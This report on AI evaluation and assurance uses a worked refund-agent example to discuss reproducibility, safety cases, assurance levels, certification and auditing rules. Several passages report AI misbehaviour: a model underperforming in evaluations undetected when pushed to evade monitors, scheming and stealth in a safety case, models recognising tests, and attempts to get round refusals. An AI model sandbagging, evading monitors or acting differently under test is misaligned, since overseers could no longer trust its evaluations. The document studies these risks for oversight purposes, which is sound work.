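- Consider how the system performs in different languages and cultures.

The eight principles are sensible, but two evaluators could follow all of them and still get different scores on GSM8K, because the principles don't specify a length limit or a way to extract answers. They also don't define how close two results must be to count as the same.

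Members left five questions open: whether every evaluation needs a theory of how harm would occur, what to prioritise when money and time are short, what information to withhold, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole systems instead of models. The last question affects the retailer's agent most, because the agent is a whole system.

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises answers that some members have since proposed. Canada's institute favours openness about purposes and methods but would withhold dangerous data and techniques for getting past safeguards. France's recommends identifying the decision a test will inform, then starting with quick tests to see whether longer ones are worthwhile. Singapore's describes how to test whole systems using fixed rules, AI judges and people. These are individual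 institutes' views, which the network has not adopted as a joint method.

The July guide is more specific than the principles, but narrower. It is for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks to run automated tests of models, mostly of their capabilities. It does not cover how to build a test or interpret the results. It also leaves out agents, adversarial testing, models' tendencies, assessments that need specialist judgement, studies of how much a model helps people, and long open-ended tasks.

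Neither of the insurer's claims fits within those limits. The claim about unauthorised payments concerns what an agent tends to do, and the engineers wrote their own test for it. The claim about dangerous help needs adversarial testing and studies with people. The guide would cover an automated biology test, but not how the insurer should interpret a score of 60%. The International Network notes that many of its practices also apply to agents, and it refers readers to other work for the rest.

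Even the guide's numerical advice needs care. It suggests, as a starting point, using 70% to 80% of the questions to tune the set-up and keeping 20% to 30% for the final result. If the engineers kept 20% of their 500 requests, they would have 100, of which about 20 would fall outside the refund policy. The agent could handle all 20 correctly and still wrongly pay 14% of such requests in general. The guide notes in a footnote that the number of questions matters more than the percentage.

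NIST has started to fill some of the gaps. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a first draft, published on 24 November 2026, on studies that measure how much AI helps people do a task. SI stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's term for AI. The draft will not be final before comments close on 22 February 2027. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes another draft, published in August, as a four-stage method for designing tests around an organisation's own needs. This could suit the retailer, but if every organisation designs its own test, their results will be hard to compare. The network plans to work on agents next.

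### Rules and standards from other bodies

The International Network points out that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires, not just advises, developers that sign it to show that their model evaluations are reproducible and have internal and external validity. This requirement is in an appendix to the code. A result has internal validity if it comes from the model and not from a fault in the test, such as a wrong file name. The code does not define how much two evaluators' scores may differ for a result to count as reproducible, so a developer and a regulator could interpret the requirement differently.

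STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025, lists what developers should disclose about their evaluations, starting with chemical and biological benchmarks, and includes a short template. It helps outsiders judge how carefully a developer ran a test, but does not specify which test to run or what score is acceptable.

The Frontier Model Forum's report on third-party assessment describes practices its member companies use or have considered, which the forum says are not prescribed standards. The members often differ in their aims and approaches, and the forum acknowledges that the lack of technical standards makes assessors' results difficult to compare.

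Formal standards give less detail about how to run a test. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management, covers how an organisation runs its AI work, not how to measure an agent's failure rate. ISO and IEC also have standards on AI testing, and in 2025 NIST outlined a general framework for designing tests, which it hopes will fit with them. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been working on standards to support the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring. Handling a shop's refunds would not normally count as one of these uses.

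### Why practice has not settled

In the network's first exercise, government testers got scores 6.5 points apart on school maths until they compared their code. Several of the usual explanations (the speed of AI development, weak theory, poor access to models, secrecy and commercial interests) did not apply. The model was not changing, anyone could download it, the benchmarks were public, and the testers had no product to sell.

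The other causes still matter. Speed makes it harder to write a guide that stays relevant. The network took 20 months from its founding to complete its first guide, and it still has to write one for agents.

There is also good evidence that evaluators have only a weak theory of what affects a result. The teams in the hacking tests chose settings they thought might matter, and were somewhat surprised that most did not. Asking the models for more structured reasoning did not help and sometimes seemed to hurt. In the fraud tests, a larger version of one model did worse than the smaller one, and Korea's institute could not establish why. If evaluators can't predict which details affect a result, they have to record and control all of them, which is expensive.

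The evidence on access comes mostly from testers, such as those who told Axios about their short test windows and capped connections. Suppose a tester wants to run an agent on all 1,404 tasks from the fraud exercise, each task takes 20 calls to the model, and the tester's share of the connection allows 15 calls a minute. One run would take about 31 hours, and five would take six and a half days. A tester with three days could finish two runs at most and would learn little about the agent's consistency. Better access would allow more runs, but two testers could still grade an unfinished fraud differently.

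Secrecy matters mainly for dangerous abilities. An evaluator who publishes a good test of weapons knowledge may help someone build a weapon, and may also spoil the test by letting developers train on it. Sharing the test privately with one other qualified evaluator avoids much of this problem. Another approach is NIST's programme of tests on blind data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the programme will start with only a few models and tasks, and that NIST has warned against reading too much into early results. The need for secrecy does not explain why there is no standard test for handling refunds, since such a test would reveal nothing dangerous.

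The argument about commercial incentives is plausible but has less direct evidence than the others. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with companies because access is voluntary, and that short test windows and limited connections seem to result from this. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that companies may be unable to share some of what an outsider needs because it is commercially sensitive. These statements show that companies control the conditions of testing, but not that they have used that control to prevent a common method.

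Evaluators seem to disagree mostly because the theory is weak and they lack a detailed common procedure. Poor access and secrecy make it harder for them to discover and fix the disagreement.

### Whether standards would come too early

Standards could make matters worse if they lock in today's poor methods. If a regulator in 2024 had required models to score 95% on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 would have passed in Singapore and the United States but failed in Britain, even after the institutes corrected their code. The rule would also soon have been useless, because the institutes already thought the benchmark was probably too easy to separate good models. NFHA warns that developers often optimise their models for evaluation frameworks, which would make an outdated test even worse.

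One reply is to standardise reporting and procedure first and set pass marks later. Requiring evaluators to disclose their length limits and answer-extraction code would have exposed the problem with GSM8K, and the same rule would apply just as well to a harder benchmark. It would also help show how much evaluators' results differ, which people need to know before they can set a sensible pass mark.

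This argument is persuasive for reporting, but procedures can become outdated too. Five attempts per task were enough in the hacking tests, where more attempts hardly reduced the uncertainty, but five would be far too few to find a failure that happens once in a thousand attempts. A standard should require evaluators to justify the number of attempts rather than fix it at five, and it should have a review date.

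The insurer has to decide now whether to cover the agent, so it can't wait for an agreed pass mark. It can still write a limit into its contract with the retailer, along with a rule for when evaluators disagree. For example, if two evaluators' results normally fall within 9 points of each other, the contract could require both teams to compare their logs whenever the gap is larger, before either company relies on the result.

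## Writing an assurance statement from the evidence

Someone has to turn the test results into a claim the insurer can rely on. They also have to show why the results support that claim and not a stronger one.

### The safety case

Engineers call the full argument a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a given context, and says they were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965.

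A safety case for the refund agent could be short. The retailer's main claim, that fewer than one request in 10,000 leads to an unauthorised payment, rests on two smaller claims. The first is that the agent wrongly approves fewer than one request in 1,000, and the second is that the payment check stops at least 90% of those mistakes. The main claim follows only if the check stops real mistakes as reliably as planted ones. The engineers should write down this condition and then look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument could fail, such as a lie that gets past both the agent and the check.

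Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, build a longer case of this kind for hacking. They start with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and narrow it step by step to particular attacks, to tasks that stand for those attacks, and finally to test scores. For the claim that a model cannot give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, the same approach needs five premises:

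1. The developer has identified the ways in which a novice could use the model to make a weapon.
2. The test tasks stand for those threats, so a model that fails the tasks could not give serious help.
3. The testers brought out the model's full ability.
4. The model did not hold back.
5. The version they tested is the version people use.

If any premise is false, a low score no longer supports the claim, although the claim could still be true. Suppose an assessor thinks each premise is 90% likely to hold, independently of the others. The chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. To be 95% confident in the whole argument, the assessor would need to be about 99% confident in each premise. Goemans and colleagues treat their claims as either true or false, but suggest that later work could attach probabilities in this way. The probabilities would be matters of opinion, but the insurer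 could use them to see how small doubts about each premise produce a much larger doubt about the whole argument.

### Which premises have evidence behind them

Experts have to judge whether the list of threats is complete. Goemans and colleagues recommend starting with the easiest attacks, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. Barnett and Thiergart (*Declare and Justify*, 2024) think developers may be able to justify such a list for human misuse, if their experts can find every route a malicious person could. They are more doubtful when the threat is an AI system acting on its own, because it might notice routes that people miss.

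Experts can also be wrong about what a threat requires. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. DeepMind argued that to do so, a model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans and some awareness of its own situation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) disputes this with the example of the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. That damage required no stealth, only access to the update system and a failure of the usual controls.

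Experiments can provide some evidence that the tasks represent the threats. Testers can give the tasks to people with different levels of skill and use their scores to set the danger threshold. In the hacking template, a model fails if it raises a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. But volunteers don't have a real attacker's motives, and a developer that wants to release its model may prefer tasks the model does badly on. The review of DeepMind's case found moderate support for the claim that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. The six reviewers deliberately tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias, so another team might have judged the case more favorably. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on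 the model's release.

Evidence about elicitation is most convincing when testers have more access than attackers will have. Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving testers a model without safety training and letting them train it further, while the public gets only a monitored service. This advantage disappears if the developer publishes the model's weights, because attackers can then do the same. Testers can also set the danger threshold low, so that a later improvement in technique does not immediately make the model dangerous. Deciding how much margin to leave again requires judgement.

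The premise that the model did not hold back has become harder to defend. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues called deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, hypothetical and thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform in evaluations undetected when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. This shows that the model can sandbag, but not that it does so unprompted. Further training on the test tasks can bring out some hidden ability, but it may fail if the worked examples are poor. Testers therefore still have to judge whether a low score reflects the model's real ability, especially as models can often recognise a test.

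Good records could confirm whether the tested version is the one in use. For now, outsiders mostly have to trust the developer, because none of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall studied lets them match a reply to the evaluated version.

Feakins and colleagues object that a case built on these premises relies too heavily on tests of a finished model. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not just because nothing went wrong in a test. A developer could add similar evidence by showing what it did during training to limit the model's knowledge of weapons, though Feakins and colleagues accept that the scale of the training data makes it impossible to remove all such knowledge. The retailer can provide design evidence more easily, because its refund cap and payment check limit harm.

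### "Can" and "cannot"

It takes much less evidence to show that a model can do something than to show that it cannot. OpenAI's assessment of Astra illustrates this. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

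By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer. It had also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI still had to judge whether this amounted to "many" systems, but it no longer had to ask whether its testers had tried hard enough or whether the model had held back, as it would have if the tests had found nothing.

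A developer may have to decide whether to release a model before it can show that the model can or cannot do something dangerous. Anthropic was in this position with Claude Opus 4. The company's policy requires stricter safeguards if a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability, or if Anthropic has not determined that the model is far enough below that level. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, May 2025) explains that the company did not yet know whether Claude Opus 4 needed the stricter safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but applied them anyway. They included AI filters that check prompts and replies for weapons content, and more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft.

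OpenAI has made similar decisions. *ChatGPT agent* reports that the company switched on biological and chemical safeguards without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. *GPT-5.3-Codex* reports that OpenAI did the same with safeguards against hacking.

These precautions have drawbacks, since filters sometimes block legitimate questions. They also don't remove the need to show that a model cannot do something. When Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, it still had to rule out the need for the next level up, which meant claiming that the model could not reach a higher threshold.

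Once a developer relies on safeguards, its safety case has to show that they work. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that arguments about safeguards would eventually replace arguments from inability, as has now happened for Astra's hacking skills. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's test of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made five would have a 36% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI therefore adds filters and account monitoring, and a full case would need evidence about how well all these safeguards work together.

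### Four levels of assurance

How much confidence an outsider can have in a safety case depends on what they could check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit. Its cost estimates are very uncertain, and the readiness column gives its forecasts from January 2026.

| Level | Access | What auditors take on trust | Time and cost | Readiness |
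|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of the model through its ordinary interface, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the system's internal workings, safety cases, samples of training records, and staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them | Months, $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
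| AAL-3, high | All models, training data and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years, perhaps several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Everything in AAL-3, plus checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | That nobody has found a wholly new way to evade the checks | Continuous, perhaps several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

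Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable when they wrote. The date they gave for AAL-2 has passed, but it depended on companies investing in ways to protect their secrets and on auditors standardising their methods. They thought AAL-3 would be very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible without further research.

An AAL-1 auditor might report that it found no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a system can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. This is a weaker claim than saying the system cannot do so. An AAL-2 auditor could add that it had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that the audited model was the deployed one, which would better support the premise about versions. A high level means that the auditor is confident in the conclusion, not that the system is safe, and the conclusion could be that the safeguards are very poor.

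The retailer is unlikely to buy such an audit, because out-of-policy requests put about £160,000 a year at risk (4,000 requests at £40 each), less than even an AAL-1 audit would probably cost. It makes more sense for the model's developer to pay for one audit and share the results with all its customers. The developer could also give customers a safety case for the model, which they could build into their own safety cases. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) finds that frontier developers do not currently do this.

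### A statement for the refund agent

The safety case did not define "severe harm", so DeepMind's reviewers had to choose their own definition. They could not tell whether "the model" included its tools and filters, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also wanted to know how long the case would remain valid. The retailer can avoid these problems by answering the same questions in its statement.

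| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| System | Refund agent release 41, using model snapshot M-2026-09-15 at temperature zero and medium reasoning, with the instructions, filters, tools and payment check recorded for that release. |
| Claim | Under the conditions below, we are 95% confident that fewer than one request in 10,000 leads to an unauthorised payment. This means money or store credit sent for a request outside our refund policy of 1 October 2026, judged from the order record and what the customer sent us. |
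| Tests and error | In November 2026, our engineers ran 6,000 requests once each, chosen at random from the past year, with no more than one per customer. The agent approved none of the 240 that were outside the policy. It wrongly declined 115 of the other 5,760 (2.0%, with a margin of 0.4 points). The payment check blocked all 36 unauthorised payments that we planted, which we copied from mistakes by earlier versions. Our 95% figure allows for chance, but not for mistakes by the employees who sorted the requests. |
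| Conditions of use | English-language requests through our website, refunds of up to £100, the payment check switched on, and no more than 6% of requests outside the policy. |
| Not tested | Organised attempts to trick the agent, customers who change their story after a refusal, and whether the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. We did not test whether the model can help with weapons, and have not checked the developer's report on this. |
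| End of validity | 28 February 2027, or earlier if any part of the system or the refund policy changes, if more than 6% of a month's requests are outside the policy, or if we find six unauthorised payments. |

Because of the payment check, 3,700 clean tests would have been just enough instead of 30,000, but the larger set of 6,000 lets the claim survive a rise in bad requests. With no mistakes in 240 out-of-policy requests, the agent's rate of wrong approvals on such requests is plausibly no higher than 1.5%. If 6% of requests are outside the policy and the check misses 10% of the mistakes:

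1.5% × 6% × 10% ≈ 0.009%, or slightly less than one in 10,000

The limit of six payments also comes from a calculation. An agent exactly at the agreed rate would make two or three unauthorised payments in three months on average, and six or more only about 4% of the time. The insurer might ask for a lower limit, since some unauthorised payments will never be discovered.

The retailer's marketing department might prefer something shorter. Here the phrases in bold have no support in the evidence:

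> **Independent** tests **prove** that our refund agent **is safe**. It **never** pays out when it shouldn't, and it is **99.99% accurate**. The model behind it **cannot help anyone build a weapon**, so **every customer** can rely on it **for years to come**.

| Phrase | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| Independent | The retailer's own engineers ran the tests. |
| prove | The tests give 95% confidence, if the planted payments resemble real mistakes. |
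| is safe | The claim covers only one kind of failure. |
| never | A rate just under the limit would still mean almost ten unauthorised payments a year. |
| 99.99% accurate | The agent wrongly declined 2% of legitimate requests. |
| cannot help anyone build a weapon | The retailer did not test this and has not checked the developer's report. |
| every customer | The statement covers only English-language requests through the website. |
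| for years to come | The statement expires within months, or at the next change to the system. |

The "99.99%" is probably the most misleading phrase, because it looks like a test result. Someone has subtracted the limit of one unauthorised payment in 10,000 from 100% and called the result accuracy. A measure of accuracy would also count legitimate refunds that the agent declined as errors.

### Why test without certifying

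Evaluations can be useful even if they can't support a certificate. They find faults that developers can fix, such as the five wrong payments in the retailer's first 500 requests.

These figures also help people compare versions. Astra refused 91.5% of one set of requests, and its predecessor refused 59% of the same set. This is good evidence that the newer model is better at refusing this kind of request, but it doesn't show how often a real attacker would succeed.

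Finally, a worrying result can trigger a closer look or a precaution, as Astra's early scores did. The AI Security Institute has described testing models in stages. Automated tests take a few days, and if they suggest a concerning increase in ability, specialists spend one or two weeks on manual tests. If the results are still concerning, several weeks of further work follow, which can include studies of how much the model helps people. This saves effort, but the institute did not know how reliably the quick tests detect what the slower ones would find. A clean result at the first stage therefore justifies spending less time on a model, but it is not strong evidence that the model is harmless.

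Barnett and Thiergart also think evaluations are worth running when their assumptions have little support, as long as nobody uses them to argue that a system is safe. They would let regulators halt development if a developer could not justify its assumptions. They believe many of these assumptions cannot currently be justified, so this could stop much frontier work. Anthropic's approach with Claude Opus 4 is less drastic, but it works only if the extra safeguards are good enough.

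### Qualified statements that people read as approval

Critics worry that readers will ignore the qualifications. Barnett and Thiergart warn that evaluations can create a "false sense of security". Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that become bureaucratic exercises for rubber-stamping a decision. They also discuss an objection from AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and would rather developers concentrated on collecting evidence.

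None of these papers tested how people read qualified statements, but the concern is plausible. The insurer must either cover the agent or decline, so a page of conditions is reduced to a yes or a no. An employee may copy "fewer than one in 10,000" into a spreadsheet and leave out the 6% limit on bad requests. Withholding the statement would not solve this, because the insurer might rely on the marketing version instead. It would be better to keep the conditions next to the claim and make the expiry date prominent.

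Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest also checking whether the person making the decision understands the case. They argue that a finished document is no longer good evidence of this, because teams work under time pressure and AI can write coherent text that nobody has thought through. They propose asking decision-makers to explain the argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it, and to list what they don't understand. The researchers have designed tests for this but have not yet tried them on anyone.

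The insurer could first ask whoever approves the cover what happens to the statement's claim if 12% of requests are outside the policy. The correct answer is that the statement is no longer valid, and the same tests would then support a limit of only about one in 5,500. Someone who answers that nothing changes because the agent has passed its tests has mistaken the statement for approval.

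## Who may audit or certify, and under what rules

The insurer may prefer a certificate from an outside body to the retailer's own statement. It then has to find out what the certificate covers, which could be the refund agent, the retailer's management procedures, the method used to test the agent, or the people who tested it.

### Four kinds of certificate

| Subject of the certificate | What exists | What it shows | What it leaves open |
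|---|---|---|---|
| A product | AIUC-1 for AI agents, but no widely accepted scheme for frontier models | The agent passed certain tests on a certain date | How it handles this retailer's customers |
| A management system | ISO/IEC 42001, with accreditation for the firms that certify against it | The organisation has procedures for its AI work and follows them | How often its AI makes mistakes |
| An assurance process | A few standards, such as ISO/IEC 24027 on measuring bias | The tester follows a fixed method | Whether the method gives the right answer |
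| An auditor | Some accreditation for firms, and certificates of uncertain quality for individuals | The auditor has the required skills | Whether a particular audit is correct |

A product certificate comes closest to what the insurer wants. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from AICPA, the American accountants' body, and AIUC, the organisation behind AIUC-1. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, with technical tests of the company's AI agents, which the certifier repeats every quarter.

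Quarterly retesting is frequent for a certificate, but an agent can change at any time. If the provider updates the model on a random day, the next retest will be about six and a half weeks away on average. If the update makes the agent go back to paying 5% of out-of-policy requests, and there is no separate payment check, the retailer will lose about £1,000 while its certificate is still valid.

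Certification of companies' AI management is further advanced. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation service, has been accrediting the firms that certify companies against the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001. As part of this process, it has watched firms carry out assessments in Britain, the United States, China and India. In September 2025 it reported that seven firms were close to accreditation and another 12 were working towards it.

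A certificate of this kind does not show that a model behaves safely. Suppose two retailers have the same procedure, in which engineers test the agent before every release, record its wrong payments and ask a named manager to approve the result. One manager approves the agent only if it wrongly pays fewer than 1% of out-of-policy requests, while the other accepts 10%. Both retailers keep perfect records and follow the procedure, so both could get the certificate, although one agent may make ten times as many mistakes. A good certifier might ask how the second manager arrived at 10%, but the standard contains no failure rate to compare it with.

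The model's developer has the same problem. Its staff could follow a certified procedure for assessing dangerous abilities and still underestimate them because they wrote weak prompts or the model held back. The certificate still has some value to the insurer, since a company with good procedures is more likely to know which snapshot it tested and when someone last edited a filter.

Certifying an assurance process means checking the tester's method, such as the steps of a bias audit. The UK government found few such certificates in 2025 and warned that they could imply a consensus that does not exist. For example, graders in the third joint testing exercise disagreed about whether an unfinished harmful task counts as a failure. If a certifier approved a procedure with either rule, customers might think specialists agreed on that rule.

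A certified process is also hard to change. Companies typically waited six months to a year for a certificate under the Common Criteria, a long-established cybersecurity scheme, according to a 2021 survey cited by the UK government. METR changed its task collection twice in 2026, so a certificate for its procedure might have been out of date within months.

Auditors can themselves be certified. The UK government noted that individuals could already obtain certificates in AI assurance, but that the quality of these certificates was hard to judge and that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them. Accrediting whole firms is difficult because it's hard to write a single set of requirements for firms that do different work, such as testing models for bias or reviewing a company's paperwork.

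### Why the UK started with training

In its roadmap, the UK government considered certifying people, certifying processes and accrediting firms. It chose to start with people and left product certification out of scope. Britain already had 524 companies selling AI assurance, with about 12,500 employees, but customers had no easy way to tell good work from bad. The roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

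Auditors also had no clear route into the job. Research with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found that firms trained their own auditors because outside courses were expensive and of little practical use. The government proposed to start with auditing, which it considered relatively mature, and work towards a professional certificate or register. It thought setting up a regulated professional body immediately might be premature.

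The consortium that is supposed to build this profession has since started work. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), a June post from the technology trade association techUK, reports that BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, chairs the consortium. In its first year, the consortium has to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills each kind of assurance job requires, and list the information auditors need from their clients. A professional certificate would come later. techUK leads the consortium's industry group, and its members include companies that sell audits and companies that will have to buy them.

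Training people first makes sense while methods are changing, because a trained auditor can adopt a better test without waiting for anyone to certify it. But training doesn't settle which method to use. The government institutes' specialists still got different scores on the same school maths test, and a code of ethics would not have helped them choose a length limit.

The list of information may help sooner, because if the retailer knows in advance what auditors will ask for, it can start keeping a log now. Without that notice, an auditor who asks for six months of filter changes will probably find that nobody logged them.

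### The White House accord

Who may audit has become an urgent question in the United States because the six companies covered by the White House accord of 29 September have promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan of internal controls, outside assessment and review by an independent committee of each company's board. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it.

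The companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to hold a meeting of the board committee that reviews its compliance.

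The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, quotes the White House as saying the controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This describes a goal, but an auditor would need to know how many such incidents are acceptable, in which tests, and with which safeguards switched on.

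The dates also allow a company to hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards for the auditor to apply. Those standards will be internal, so six auditors may check six companies against six different standards. An auditor could then truthfully report that a company met its own standard, which would leave the public in much the same position as the insurer with a certificate for management procedures.

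Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could have its controls audited by the firm that designed them, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but also sees unanswered questions.

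### Other rules in the United States

The federal government has a separate voluntary framework for testing frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that it came out of a White House meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies in early August. CBS News found that the White House had not released it by 10 September.

The need to keep test questions secret doesn't extend to the rest of a testing framework, such as which kinds of risk the tests cover, who marks them and whether a bad result has any consequences. Without seeing the framework, an auditor cannot apply it and a customer cannot tell what it means for a model to have gone through the tests.

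California's SB 53 is binding, but it requires disclosure rather than an audit. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing it. A developer could therefore comply while reporting that outsiders did very little.

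*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's SB 53, explains that the law relies on companies to design their own practices and publish the evidence because they hold most of the technical expertise. The law also gives government bodies powers to check companies' claims. The report adds that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

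An auditor under SB 53 would probably apply the developer's own framework, as under the accord. But under SB 53 the framework is public, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a large developer fails to follow it. The law still doesn't set a threshold, so it is less effective against a developer that promises little than against one that breaks its promises.

### The EU's duties

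The EU's AI Act comes closer to specifying a standard by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. But evaluators have not agreed on such protocols, least of all for agents.

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must normally have qualified, independent evaluators test their models as well. Exceptions include models that are at least as safe as one already assessed, and developers that have searched for qualified evaluators and failed to find any. The second exception is realistic given how few evaluators there are, but it also means that a shortage of them leads to less auditing.

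The Act has different rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. For most of these uses, the provider checks its own system against the requirements and declares that it complies, so the customer gets the provider's declaration rather than a third-party certificate. Refunds are not normally a high-risk use, so the retailer's agent is unlikely to need either.

### METR's assessment at Anthropic

In autumn 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI helps build the next model much faster, developers and governments have less time to test each one. The case is useful because METR had unusually good access and published a clear conclusion, but could not publish most of its best evidence.

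Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the arrangements for METR's work at Anthropic. METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, equivalent to about two and a half people full time. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

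The access later became more formal. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members worked in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

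Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The choice of method therefore added at least as much uncertainty as statistical error did, as in the joint testing exercises.

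METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the rate by a factor of about 1.8. Two honest auditors could therefore disagree about whether Anthropic had passed a threshold of 2 if one counted all of the acceleration and the other counted only AI's share.

### What Anthropic redacted

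Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the assessment, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

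METR negotiated permission to disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without that permission, readers might have assumed that the published evidence was all there was.

METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to combine it. Another evaluator could therefore reach a different conclusion from the same material. Outsiders cannot check this without seeing the evidence, so they have to rely on METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

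The assessment did reveal information that the public could not have found alone. In August, Anthropic had reported publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the report that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2 and added that the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators.

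The public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader would probably have imagined a much lower number, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. This is the same mistake as leaving the margin of error out of a test score, and an evaluator who had seen only the public report could not have caught it.

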